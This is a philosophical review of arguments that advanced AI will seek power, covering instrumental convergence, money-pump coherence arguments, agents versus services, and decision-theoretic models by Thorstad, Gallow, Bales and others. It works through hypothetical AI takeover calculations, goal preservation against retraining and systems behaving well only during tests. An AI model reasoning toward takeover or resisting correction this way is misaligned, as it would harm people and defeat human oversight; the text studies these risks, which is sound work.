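To test it, researchers would first need to find out which goals training produces, and good behaviour in training doesn't reveal this. For example, an assistant trained to arrange meetings might do this well while aiming to carry out the user's current request, to win the user's approval, or to keep calendars as full as possible for as long as possible. All three aims might lead it to book the same meetings during training. But the third would give it a clear reason to prevent its developer from replacing it, while the first wouldn't.

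Researchers can try to separate these aims by creating situations where they lead to different choices, such as when a user asks the assistant to cancel half of next month's meetings. Højmark and colleagues did something similar when they set the preferences of o3's grader against those of its developers. Researchers could also look inside the system for representations of its goals. If common training methods reliably produced short-term goals tied to the user's request, even in situations far from the training data, this would be evidence against the power-seeking step. It would count in favor of the step if systems had long-term goals that persisted when the task or user changed.

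They would also need to know whether power would help with those goals in the situations the system will face. An assistant whose owner gives it more computing power whenever it asks has less reason to take any. In a footnote, Bales and his co-authors cite a few studies of whether existing systems act as the thesis predicts.

Even good evidence of this kind has limits. A system may have a harmless-looking goal only because it isn't yet capable enough to pursue it in harmful ways. And a system that can recognise a test could behave well until it is in use, which is one of the survey's reasons for thinking that people might deploy dangerous AI by mistake. Tests are therefore less informative about systems that can do this, which are the ones that matter most.

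Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini advise both sides. They object to Gallow's negative results because he assumes that an AI's desires are a random sample of all possible desires. Defenders of the argument might say that the apparent constraints on future AI goals are misleading and that these goals really will be close to arbitrary. Bales and his co-authors reply that defenders who believe this should state their reasons more clearly than they have so far.

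Dung suggests that the goals of messy AI minds would be practically impossible to predict, but this doesn't meet this demand. Parents can't predict which career their child will choose, but that doesn't make every possible career equally likely.

But a goal constrained by human intentions can still be unsafe. A firm might successfully train a system to have exactly the goal its developers intended, which is to increase the firm's profits over the next twenty years. Human intentions would then have constrained the system's goal very tightly, yet money and influence would be extremely useful for achieving it. The survey's criticism shows that defenders of the power-seeking step have left out a necessary part of their argument, but not that they couldn't supply it.

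### The money pump

The power-seeking argument assumes that AI systems will have goals. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini think this assumption deserves more scrutiny. Their question is whether the systems themselves will have goals, not whether their developers do or whether training uses a reward signal. A calculator serves its owner's goals without having any of its own, and the same might be true of a much more capable machine.

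One reason to expect goals comes from what philosophers call coherence arguments, which Stephen Omohundro and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made popular in writing about AI. These arguments rely on expected utility theory. An agent that maximises expected utility assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and chooses the act a with the highest value of

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

Here P(s) is the agent's probability that the world is in state s, and U(a, s) is the utility of what happens if it does a in that state. The coherence argument then goes roughly as follows:

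1. Unless an agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility, other people can exploit it by offering it trades that it will accept and that are certain to leave it worse off.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI won't be open to such exploitation.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI will act as if it were maximising expected utility.

An expected utility maximiser looks like an agent whose goal is to bring about high-utility outcomes. So if the argument works, we can predict something important about advanced AI without knowing how anyone will build it.

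The standard illustration of exploitation is a money pump. An AI system that chooses where a company has its office might prefer Austin to Boston, Boston to Chicago, and Chicago to Austin, each strongly enough to pay $1,000 to switch. If the company starts in Austin, a landlord with property in all three cities can offer the system a series of moves.

| Move | From | To | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
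| 1 | Austin | Chicago | $1,000 |
| 2 | Chicago | Boston | $2,000 |
| 3 | Boston | Austin | $3,000 |

The system accepts every offer because it prefers each new city to the last. After three moves the company is back in Austin with $3,000 less, and the landlord can make the same offers again. No utility function fits these preferences, because Austin's number would have to be higher than Boston's, Boston's higher than Chicago's, and Chicago's higher than Austin's.

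A system that foresaw the whole series of choices might refuse the first one. Philosophers therefore look for money pumps that also work on agents with foresight. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) makes this part of his definition, so the victim pays for something it could have kept for free even though it knew in advance which choices it would face.

Avoiding cycles isn't enough to make an agent an expected utility maximiser. According to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, an agent's preferences fit expected utility theory if and only if they meet four conditions:

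- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still does when both come mixed with the same chance of some third option.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z is better than Y if the chance of X is high enough, and worse than Y if the chance of Z is high enough.

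The coherence argument needs a reason to think that advanced AI will meet every one of these conditions. The office example supports only transitivity.

### Bales and Thornley against coherence arguments

Adam Bales, who co-wrote the survey, has criticised the argument at length in his own work. He notes that nobody has found a true money pump for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid even the smallest chance of a terrible outcome. This may be odd, but the agent won't necessarily end up worse off, since the penny might save it from disaster.

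Bales also doubts that advanced AI would be completely immune to exploitation. Suppose a company has three directors. One ranks the cities Austin, Boston, Chicago, another Boston, Chicago, Austin, and the third Chicago, Austin, Boston. Each director's preferences are transitive, but by majority vote the board prefers Austin to Boston, Boston to Chicago and Chicago to Austin. Real companies survive in highly competitive markets even though their boards vote this way. Few people can run a money pump on a company, and anyone who wants to cheat it has easier methods, such as lying.

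Perfect coherence can also take an enormous amount of computation, and developers could instead put the same effort into making a system better at spotting fraud. Bales concludes that competition will probably push AI closer to expected utility maximisation, mainly in the situations it is most likely to face. This prediction is reasonable but much weaker than the argument's conclusion.

The objection of his that most damages the power-seeking step applies even if that conclusion is true. We can describe the system that kept moving offices as an expected utility maximiser by saying that it assigns high utility to being in Chicago on Tuesday, in Boston on Wednesday and in Austin on Thursday. If we can describe outcomes as finely as we like, any behaviour maximises some utility function, even a machine's random twitching. So we cannot infer from the conclusion whether an AI will seek power until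 we know something about its utility function, and we still have to ask which goals AI systems will actually have.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) challenges the argument in a different way. *There are no coherence theorems* examines the theorems that writers on AI safety cite for the claim that agents must maximise expected utility or risk avoidable losses. None of the theorems proves this claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve exploitation. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem is about policies that do worse than some alternative in at least one circumstance and better in none, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

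Money pumps are a separate kind of argument and need further assumptions. Thornley concentrates on the assumptions behind the pump for completeness. An agent who has to choose between two things will end up choosing one, but can still violate completeness, because there are two ways to have no preference. If you are indifferent between two ten-dollar bills, adding a dollar to one makes you prefer it. If you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg probably won't settle the matter. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap, and completeness rules such gaps out.

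An agent with a gap in its preferences seems exploitable. Someone could offer it either the egg plus a dollar or a second choice, between the album and the egg alone. It might move on to the second choice, because it doesn't prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. It has no preference between the album and the egg either, so it might then take the egg, having given up a dollar for nothing.

Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. An agent that has turned down the egg with the dollar won't then take the egg alone, so it takes the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, since it never preferred the egg to the album. Thornley proves that the policy protects an agent from every money pump for completeness without making it act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee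 its later offers and choices. Such an agent isn't exploitable, even though it isn't an expected utility maximiser.

Bales's point that any behaviour maximises some utility function is compatible with this. Bales allows us to redescribe the outcomes until a utility function fits what the agent does, whereas Thornley asks about the agent's preferences among a fixed set of options.

Together these arguments make it very hard to predict power-seeking from coherence alone, but they don't give us reason to think that AI will lack goals. Although Thornley's agent can't rank the egg against the album, it would still rather have the egg and a dollar than the egg alone, and it could make elaborate plans to get the dollar. An agent can want some things, and have a use for power in getting them, without a complete ranking of everything.

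### Carlsmith, Drexler and the demand for agents

The better argument for expecting future AI to have goals is that goals are useful. Carlsmith says that a system can make plans in pursuit of objectives without being an expected utility maximiser, and that its objectives needn't be simple, long-term or the same in all circumstances. The failure of coherence arguments therefore doesn't undermine his argument.

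He observes that people want AI for tasks such as developing profitable products, running experiments and achieving military aims. These tasks involve complicated and unfamiliar situations with little room for trial and error. The natural way to handle them is to work out what each action would lead to and choose one that leads to the result you want. Even a system that only answers questions might do better if it planned which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow.

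Carlsmith adds two ways developers could end up with such systems without particularly wanting them. The cheapest way to automate many different tasks might be to train one general planner and adapt it to each. He compares this to a case where the only cheap wood is flammable, so people who want tables have an incentive to make flammable ones, even though nobody wants a table to be flammable. Planning might also emerge when developers train a system hard enough on something else, such as predicting text.

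He places most weight on usefulness, and says he would be substantially comforted if planning systems turned out not to be uniquely useful. He is also cautious about the argument, because people have often wrongly assumed that a machine would need the same ability humans use for a task. For example, the self-driving cars he knew of in 2021 managed with much less than the broad understanding of their surroundings that one might have expected them to need.

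The engineer Eric Drexler gives the main argument on the other side. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he complains that people usually imagine superintelligence as the mind of a rational agent, a picture that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He suggests looking instead at what AI systems do, which is provide services by performing tasks. One system might translate documents, another might design circuits, and others might help develop new systems. A large enough collection of services could do everything people expect from general AI without any single system pursuing its own goal across all those tasks. He calls this model Comprehensive AI Services.

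Drexler's model includes agents. In *Reframing superintelligence*, a 2018 talk at EA Global, he describes them as useful products of many kinds, but not as central to it. He disagrees with Carlsmith about whether we need them to get most of what we want from advanced AI.

Carlsmith replies that services can together act as an agent. For example, a company might automate the work of its chief executive. One system proposes plans, another predicts how much each plan would earn, and a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider it legal and ethical. A fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks and assigns them to other systems. None of these systems is trying to maximise the company's earnings, but together they make and carry out plans to do so. This arrangement has an advantage over a single agent, because humans can take over some of the parts or check what passes between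 them. Carlsmith agrees that this could be a useful safeguard, but suspects that companies will want to remove the humans once they become the slowest part.

Bales and colleagues' survey used Auto-GPT as its example of an attempt to build agents. This program gave ChatGPT access to the internet and let it work through tasks. They remarked that the great interest in such agents might mean that systems with goals would become the norm. By 2026, AI agents had become ordinary commercial products. People give them a programming or research task, and the agents plan, use other software, check the results and try again if something fails.

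This is good evidence for Carlsmith's claim about incentives. In 2021 he said that most AI systems weren't planners of this kind, which might suggest that planners wouldn't be very important to the economy. That evidence is now gone. Drexler's view is harder to test this way, because he expected people to build agents and denied only that progress depended on them. But if customers buy agents because they find them useful, the risk is about the same whether or not developers could have done without them.

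The spread of agents has less clear implications for power-seeking. An agent asked to fix a bug has a goal in Carlsmith's undemanding sense, because it plans, acts and adjusts its plan to get the bug fixed. But that goal may disappear when the task is finished, and control over humanity would not help with such a short task. Money, influence and continued operation would all be useful to an agent asked to run a business at a profit for the next ten years. The market success of agents that do short tasks is only weak evidence about what agents with long-term goals would do.

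## Useful power, pursued power and catastrophic pursuit

Thorstad builds his June 2026 paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, around two distinctions. The first is between what would be useful to an agent and what it will pursue, and the second is between pursuing some power and pursuing enough to disempower humanity. An agent that runs a business for ten years has a use for money and influence, but it might refuse to bribe an official even if the bribe would raise profits. An agent that does pay bribes might still have no interest in overthrowing the government.

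### Three claims about power

Bostrom's statement of the instrumental convergence thesis covers both what would be useful to agents and what they are likely to pursue. Thorstad treats these as separate claims, names them, and adds a third, which he thinks the argument for catastrophe needs:

1. Goal Realization: there are several things that would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
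2. Goal Pursuit: there are several things that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: there are several things that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its power.

(Thorstad calls these things "values", but he means money, survival and the like, not moral principles.)

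Unlike Goal Realization, Goal Pursuit is a claim about agents, who usually have several goals, and what helps with one goal can damage another. Thorstad uses himself as an example. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He admits that he might occasionally compromise these values, but he wouldn't abandon them even for a great gain.

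Catastrophic Goal Pursuit differs from Goal Pursuit in degree. Thorstad hopes to receive his salary every month, so he pursues money. Far fewer people rob banks to get it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because people expect to fail, but also because most find the idea of ruling the world rather unappealing.

The bank example shows that an agent won't necessarily pursue what would be useful to it. AI systems might still lack scruples, since some people do rob banks and a machine might care only about the money. But anyone who expects machines to be like that needs a reason beyond the usefulness of money.

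Thorstad also quotes other philosophers' definitions of the thesis, all of which are versions of Goal Realization. Dung defines it as the claim that certain goals are instrumentally useful for a wide range of final goals and situations. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini define it as the claim that subgoals such as acquiring resources and resisting shutdown are useful for a wide variety of final goals. Ngo and Bales extend this to "almost any final goal", but they too mention only usefulness.

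Defining the thesis this narrowly is fine if one argues separately for the rest. Dung does this by giving three conditions under which an optimizer will attempt what is useful to it. Bales and his co-authors claim only that a system might adopt such subgoals. So the quotations show that citing the thesis isn't enough, but not that its defenders have nothing else to offer.

### How misaligned a system would have to be

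The most common informal case for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is what Thorstad calls the argument from misalignment. Its two premises are that humanity will soon deploy a wide range of misaligned agents and that misaligned agents would probably pursue things such as power to a catastrophic degree.

The argument works only if "misaligned" means the same thing in both premises. If trivial cases such as the green tea system count as misaligned, the first premise is easy to accept but the second isn't. The second premise is true almost by definition if only systems willing to disempower humanity count, but then the first needs a lot of support.

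Thorstad suggests two stronger kinds of misalignment that might lead an agent to pursue power catastrophically. In catastrophic underweighting, an agent places significantly less disvalue on some types of human disempowerment than it should. In rapid swamping, an agent values something else so much that it could feasibly get enough of it to outweigh the disvalue of disempowering humans.

A small example shows how the two work. Suppose the status quo is worth 60 to an agent and a failed takeover is worth 0. A successful takeover is worth 100 − w, where w is the disvalue the agent places on disempowering humans. If its chance of success is p, it tries when

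p × (100 − w) > 60

Let w be how much the agent minds disempowering humans. If a takeover is certain to succeed, the agent attempts it only if w is below 40, because the takeover is worth 40 units to it in everything else it wants. If the agent doesn't mind disempowering humans at all, w is 0, and it attempts a takeover only if its chance of success is above 0.6.

Changing the 100 to 10,000 and keeping everything else the same illustrates swamping. The table gives the chance of success the agent would need before trying.

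| Disvalue placed on disempowering humans (w) | Takeover worth 100 − w | Takeover worth 10,000 − w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 60% | above 0.6% |
| 20 | above 75% | above 0.6% |
| 39 | above 98% | above 0.6% |
| 50 | never tries | above 0.6% |
| 5,000 | never tries | above 1.2% |
| 9,950 | never tries | never tries |

An agent with a w of 50 would turn down a takeover worth 100 − w even if it were sure to succeed. If the takeover were worth 10,000 − w, the same agent would gamble on a 1% chance of success. It minds disempowering humans as much as before (w is still 50), but it has far more to gain.

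Thorstad overstates his case when he writes that defenders must show that artificial agents will be "utterly unconcerned with the consequences" of disempowering humanity. An agent with a w of 39 minds disempowering humans almost as much as it wants everything it would gain, but it will take over if it is sure enough of success. Thorstad's own description of swamping allows for such agents.

His definition of catastrophic underweighting, on the other hand, is too weak to support the power-seeking step. Suppose a well-designed agent would have a w of 1,000 and this one has a w of 50. It underweights human disempowerment by a factor of twenty, but if a takeover would gain it only 40 units, it will still leave humans in charge. The power-seeking step requires agents whose w is lower than what they would gain from a takeover, regardless of how high w should be.

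If success is certain, both kinds of misalignment depend on this comparison between w and the gain, but they have different causes and so different remedies. Developers could reduce underweighting by making a system care more about people, and swamping by giving it goals that it can finish. A system whose goal is to prove one theorem may need only a few computers, in which case it would gain nothing from owning the rest.

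The example doesn't fit agents that rule out some actions entirely. A person may refuse to torture a prisoner whatever the reward, and an AI system might likewise treat seizing power as forbidden. No finite w can represent such a rule, because no gain can outweigh it. Training may or may not be able to produce a rule this firm.

The example also applies to Dung's argument. If a system is capable in his sense and knows that it is, its p is close to 1. But if its w is 50, it still leaves humans in charge in the first version of the example.

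We can't tell from the definitions alone whether developers will build systems as badly misaligned as the step requires. Thorstad doubts they will, partly because language models already show a good deal of moral understanding.

### A wide range of agents, or only some

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a claim about a wide range of agents. Carlsmith's fourth premise is only that some misaligned systems will seek power, and Dung's argument requires just one that tries to disempower humanity. Thorstad nevertheless says that Carlsmith's argument needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit to support its last two premises, that humanity will lose its power and that this will be an existential catastrophe.

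The power-seeking step does not strictly require Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Suppose almost every kind of capable AI would refuse to harm people, but one firm deploys an exception that can take over the world and has the goal of doing so. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is then false, while Carlsmith's fourth premise and Dung's are both true. So even if Thorstad is right that nobody has established Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, it doesn't follow that the power-seeking step fails.

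Thorstad could answer that the fire brigade relies on records of past arson, not on the thought that fire is useful for many purposes. There are no records of past AI takeovers, which is largely why instrumental convergence seemed attractive. It offered a prediction about systems not yet built without requiring much knowledge of their goals. If only a narrow range of agents would go to catastrophic lengths, defenders need some reason to think that developers will build one of those. Thorstad makes a similar point at the end of his paper, where he suggests that the argument needs more substantive assumptions about the agents' design, training and motives.

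This is a sensible answer, but it changes the criticism. Defenders now have to supply evidence about actual systems, as Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini also ask. They may not need much evidence, since small chances add up across many different systems.

Thorstad has a better answer available against Carlsmith. He points out that people defend Carlsmith's third premise, Alignment Difficulty, by saying that it is hard to find useful goals for which power would not be valuable. That defence does need a claim about a wide range of goals, because if only a few odd goals led to a catastrophic pursuit of power, it would be much easier to find a useful goal that didn't.

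Even so, dangerous goals can be hard to avoid, even if they are rare, when you can't tell which goal a system has. Dung's case for misalignment relies mostly on how hard it is to specify and instil a goal, so Thorstad's answer weakens Dung's argument less than Carlsmith's.

A lone power-seeker might also face resistance from all the AI systems that don't seek power. That resistance would lower the probability of Carlsmith's fifth premise, that the problem grows until humanity has lost its power. It wouldn't affect Dung's fifth premise, given what he means by "capable".

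### What humanity would lose

So far w has stood for the disvalue of disempowering humans, as if that were a single thing. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three forms of it:

- Domination: AI systems have illegitimate power over people, which lets them make people do things they otherwise wouldn't. Power over others can be legitimate, as when a basketball coach decides who plays where with the team's consent and for its benefit.
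- Incapacitation: people lose the capacity to build a flourishing life, for example because they can't get food and shelter or form social connections.
- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over the shape of civilisation.

Dung's definition of disempowerment is closest to permanent disenfranchisement. But humanity could lose most of its influence without being much incapacitated. Bales imagines AI systems that build a civilisation across the Milky Way and leave people most of the resources on Earth. People would have no say in nearly everything that happened in the galaxy, but they could still live well. Thorstad takes Bales's work to show that many forms of disempowerment could fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

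This matters for the payoff example because an agent could have a different w for each form. It might place an enormous disvalue on letting people starve and hardly any on excluding them from decisions about distant stars.

Bales also finds an ambiguity in the word "power". The instrumental convergence thesis is about power to do things, whereas domination involves power over someone else. Whenever one party gains power over another, the other loses power, but one party can gain power to do things without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may get rich, which lets her do more, but her patients can do more as well. So even if AI systems gain power, it doesn't follow that humans will lose it.

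AI systems might still have reasons to disempower people, either to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales notes that these reasons would give them a motive only within a "Goldilocks zone", where they are strong enough to control humans but not so strong that human labour is useless to them and human resistance harmless. Force would also have to work better than trade. In the example, good terms of trade would give the agent more than 60 from the status quo, and the threat of retaliation would lower its chance of a successful takeover.

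AI systems might also take resources that people need. There is no Goldilocks zone for this, because a system could take land or energy from people who were neither useful nor threatening to it.

The arguments for incapacitation and disenfranchisement depend heavily on whether AI systems have what Bales calls broadly-scoped goals, which cover long periods and large scales. His example is a stock-trading system that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. Such goals also make swamping more plausible. Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if future systems are radically more capable than humans, have such goals and pursue power without limit. But he considers the existing arguments for these assumptions speculative, and he guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably.

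### Svarc's objection to *AI Survival Stories*

In 2025, the journal *Philosophy of AI* published an exchange on how much power AI systems would want. It began with *AI Survival Stories*, in which Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive AI. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If extremely powerful systems appear, their goals might keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

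They use "destroying humanity" to mean causing extinction, near-extinction or a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. The term excludes a future in which AI systems govern but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. Dung would probably count such a future as disempowerment if it were permanent.

The dispute is over what Cappelen and his co-authors call the alignment survival story, in which AI systems' goals keep humanity safe. One of their several reasons for doubting it is instrumental convergence. They argue that seizing control of the Earth would help AI systems accomplish whatever goals they have, and add that more capable organisms generally use more resources.

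Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objects that the instrumental convergence thesis doesn't establish how much power a system will seek, or how it will weigh power against other things it values. A father needs some power to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that more is always better for him. More capable agents may need more resources, but their goals may also be more varied, and could include deferring to humans, avoiding violent conflict or respecting certain procedures.

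Svarc says his opponents need a much stronger claim, which he calls Instrumental Power Risk. This is the claim that, for a wide range of goals an AI might plausibly have, its best chance of getting what it wants, all things considered, is to pursue power even if this destroys humanity.

Svarc's criticism is close to Thorstad's, but they ask for different claims. Svarc's claim, Instrumental Power Risk, is about what would be best for an agent given its own goals. In the payoff example, it means that p × (100 − w) is greater than 60 for a wide range of goals. Thorstad's claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is about what agents will probably do. Getting from Svarc's claim to Thorstad's requires the further assumption that the agents will recognise their best option and take it.

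Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) answered in a set of responses to critics published on the same day as Svarc's commentary. They are "sympathetic to the general point" that AI systems might want power without wanting it enough to cause extinction, and they accept that the exact force of arguments from instrumental convergence is still under investigation. But they deny that they needed anything as strong as Instrumental Power Risk. They say they never claimed to prove that alignment will fail, and that instrumental convergence was one of several considerations that lower its probability of success.

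They also suggest strengthening the argument by assuming more about the conditions AI systems will live in, which could be quite hostile. Developers might constantly destroy AI systems and replace them with better ones, expropriate their labour and frustrate most of their goals. In the payoff example, this would lower the value of the status quo, say from 60 to 10. An agent with a w of 50 would previously have refused even a certain takeover, worth 100 − w. It is still just as averse to disempowering humans, but because it has much less to lose, it now tries if its chance of success is above 20%.

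With this addition, Cappelen and colleagues divide the argument into three questions: how likely an AI is to seek power and self-preservation, how likely humanity is to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen. Multiplying invented probabilities of 50%, 40% and 20%, for example, gives 4%.

That could be enough for their purposes, because they only want to lower the probability of alignment by a few percentage points. In one sample calculation in their original article, each of the four ways to survive has a 50% chance of working if the ones before it fail, so the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Subtracting the 4 percentage points from the chance of alignment leaves 46%, which raises the probability of destruction to 6.75%.

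Svarc is right about what the thesis entails, and his opponents more or less concede it. Their reply defends a much weaker claim than Dung's claim that a misaligned AI able to disempower humanity will try to do so. It also makes the danger depend partly on how people behave, since the second of their three questions is about human conduct. Their original article had already recommended that people try treating AI systems as partners and giving them rights, in the hope of making the systems more willing to live in peace with humans.

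## Decision-theoretic tests of instrumental convergence

Svarc and Thorstad both object that the usefulness of power doesn't settle what an agent will do. Decision theory can show more exactly what does follow. Philosophers who use it assume that an agent is rational, leave its goals open, and work out which choices a random set of goals would favour, so they don't have to model any particular AI system. This method requires an account of what it is for an act to promote a goal, and Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument requires one too. The two main works in this area rely on expected utility.

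In his 2024 *Philosophical Studies* article *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, about whose desires we know nothing. He asks whether her rationality alone makes some choices more likely than others. He thinks one could reasonably doubt that a superintelligence must have desires, or that training it for a task would leave it with random ones. But he grants both assumptions to see whether Bostrom's argument works with them.

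Like Thorstad, Gallow separates what would be useful to an agent from what it will pursue. Being a billionaire might help him with his projects, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he might well fail. An argument for catastrophe has to show that pursuing power would be rational for Sia, so Gallow tests that claim.

### Drawing desires at random

Gallow represents Sia's desires with a number D(W) for each way the world might turn out, W. The expected utility of an act A is then

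EU(A) = Σ P_A(W) × D(W)

where P_A(W) is how likely Sia thinks W is if she does A. He calls her desires randomly sampled if our beliefs about them meet three conditions:

1. We expect every outcome to satisfy her equally well. Call this expected value μ.
2. For each outcome, she is as likely to value it at a given amount above μ as at the same amount below.
3. Learning how much she values some outcomes tells us nothing about how much she values the others.

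Gallow proves that when Sia faces a single choice between two acts, such as taking humanity's resources or leaving them alone, she is equally likely to prefer either. For any desires that favour taking the resources, we can reflect every value around μ, so that an outcome she valued at 10 above μ is now 10 below. The new desires reverse her preference and are exactly as probable as the old ones. So in a choice like this, knowing that Sia is rational doesn't help us predict what she will do.

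He also argues that the outcomes should be detailed enough to record which act Sia chose. For example, she might want to calculate the digits of π and have to decide whether to take a break to seize more matter. She might hate taking breaks, but the model would exclude that possibility from the start if the outcomes recorded only how many digits she ended up with.

With three or more acts, a small bias appears. Here Gallow assumes that Sia's desires for each outcome follow the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ. Our uncertainty about the expected utility of A then has a standard deviation of

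σ × √(Σ P_A(W)²)

The standard deviation of A's expected utility is σ if A leads to one outcome for certain, but about 0.71σ if A is a coin toss between two outcomes, because a weaker liking for one outcome often offsets a strong liking for the other. An act needs an unusually high expected utility to beat several rivals, and an act with a certain outcome is more likely to have one. If Sia chooses between one certain outcome and two separate coin tosses, she picks the certain outcome about 37% of the time and each coin toss just under 32% of the time. So she is biased towards acts that leave less to chance.

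### Keeping desires and keeping options

Gallow finds two more biases when Sia makes several choices in a row. One of them supports Bostrom's claim that agents will protect their goals. Suppose Sia will soon choose between two projects, a and b, but first has to decide whether to let someone change her desires. If she agrees, she will prefer a and choose it. The tree has three possible results:

- She changes her desires and gets a.
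- She keeps her desires and gets a.
- She keeps her desires and gets b.

Sia makes the first decision with her present desires. She compares the first result with whichever of the other two she likes better, since she can choose between those later. If we draw her desire for each result independently from the same continuous distribution, each result has a one in three chance of being her favourite, so she keeps her desires with probability two in three. Gallow says only that this probability is above 50%, and that the same mechanism should operate in many other decisions.

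The other bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose someone offers Sia a different prize on each of five days, and the game ends when she takes one. On the first day she can take that day's prize or wait for one of the other four. She is as likely to prefer the first prize to any given later one as the reverse, but the first has only a one in five chance of being her favorite, so she waits 80% of the time.

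Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should handle a series of choices. A "sophisticated" chooser predicts what her later self will do and takes that as given, while a "resolute" chooser picks the best overall plan and sticks to it. Gallow finds that both are biased towards keeping options open, though for different reasons. A resolute Sia usually waits because four of her five plans start with waiting.

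Only one of the five goals on Bostrom's list receives support.

| Goal | Does Gallow find a bias towards it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving one's desires | Yes, in many decisions | Sia can still choose what she now wants |
| Survival | No | An option that allows more choices may be more dangerous |
| Cognitive enhancement | No | Sia can't foresee what she would choose if she were smarter |
| Better technology | No | Its results can be hard to predict |
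| More resources | No | They don't generally leave less to chance |

Gallow concludes that the thesis is "mostly false", which seems too strong. He shows that for most of these goals, there are some decisions in which Sia is no more likely than not to pursue them. Bostrom claimed that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these goals, which allows for exceptions. To refute that claim, Gallow would need to know how common the unfavourable decisions are, and he says he knows no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions an agent could face.

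### Whether giving up a goal is irrational

Goal preservation does best in Gallow's analysis, but it is the only convergent goal that Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue against in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. Suppose an AI gives up its goal of collecting stamps. It did what the goal required while it had the goal, and it stops collecting stamps only once the goal is gone, so it never neglects the means to a goal it has.

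The argument depends on a distinction between means-rationality, which is about taking suitable means to one's ends, and ends-rationality, which is about having good reasons for those ends. If the AI had excellent reasons to go on collecting stamps, its mistake concerns its ends, whereas the instrumental convergence thesis is about means. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* also considers an agent that believes some act is wrong and so might have a reason not to adopt goals that would later lead it to commit that act. Defenders of the thesis can't appeal to this reason, because the thesis doesn't assume that there are moral facts.

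An obvious reply is that the agent still has its old goal when it decides whether to adopt a new one. Suppose someone offers the stamp collector a program that will make it indifferent to stamps. When it makes the choice, it still wants only stamps, and it can foresee that running the program will lead to fewer of them. An expected utility maximiser would refuse, just as Sia usually does in Gallow's tree.

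This reply seems right about deliberate changes. Southan and colleagues' argument is more convincing about an agent that loses interest in its goal, as people do with hobbies, since that agent hasn't chosen a bad means to anything. They can also accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, because they deny only that rationality forbids giving it up. But then their conclusion does little to reassure anyone who worries about power-seeking. If developers try to retrain a system that makes long-term plans, it may resist because resisting serves its present goal, whether or not rationality requires it to.

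Some agents, such as those that care only about the result of their next action, would have no reason to protect their goals beyond that action.

### More choices without fewer humans

Gallow gives several reasons not to infer a bias towards power from a bias towards keeping one's options open. The two can seem alike because people might switch Sia off, so she could have more choices in a future without them.

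A future without humans might involve fewer choices for Sia, because dealing with other agents requires decisions. A person alone on an island, for example, never has to answer a letter, negotiate a price or decide whom to trust.

A bias towards acts that allow more choices also differs from a bias towards acts that guarantee them. Gallow imagines a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. If the game has at most ten rounds, she has eleven plans, because she can stop at any round or play them all. Ten of these begin by pulling the trigger. If she is resolute and equally likely to choose any plan, she plays the first round about 91% of the time, so the bias towards later choices makes her more likely to risk her life.

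Gallow's last reason is that "more likely" doesn't mean "likely". If you ask people for a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but still very unlikely to choose either. Sia could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening without being likely to do either.

These points count against the idea Gallow wants to test, that catastrophe is the "default outcome" of building a superintelligence. They are weaker objections to the power-seeking step. His point about other agents concerns extinction, but a conquered population would still present Sia with decisions, and she would have more control over the outcomes. And Carlsmith's fourth premise could be true even if no single system were likely to seek power.

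### Power as a range of lotteries

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis. He thinks Gallow and Thorstad have shown that it lacks a satisfactory general formulation, and he tries to supply one. His agents can have any utility function over a finite set of final outcomes, whereas the theorems of Turner and colleagues apply to agents that collect rewards over time in one kind of model.

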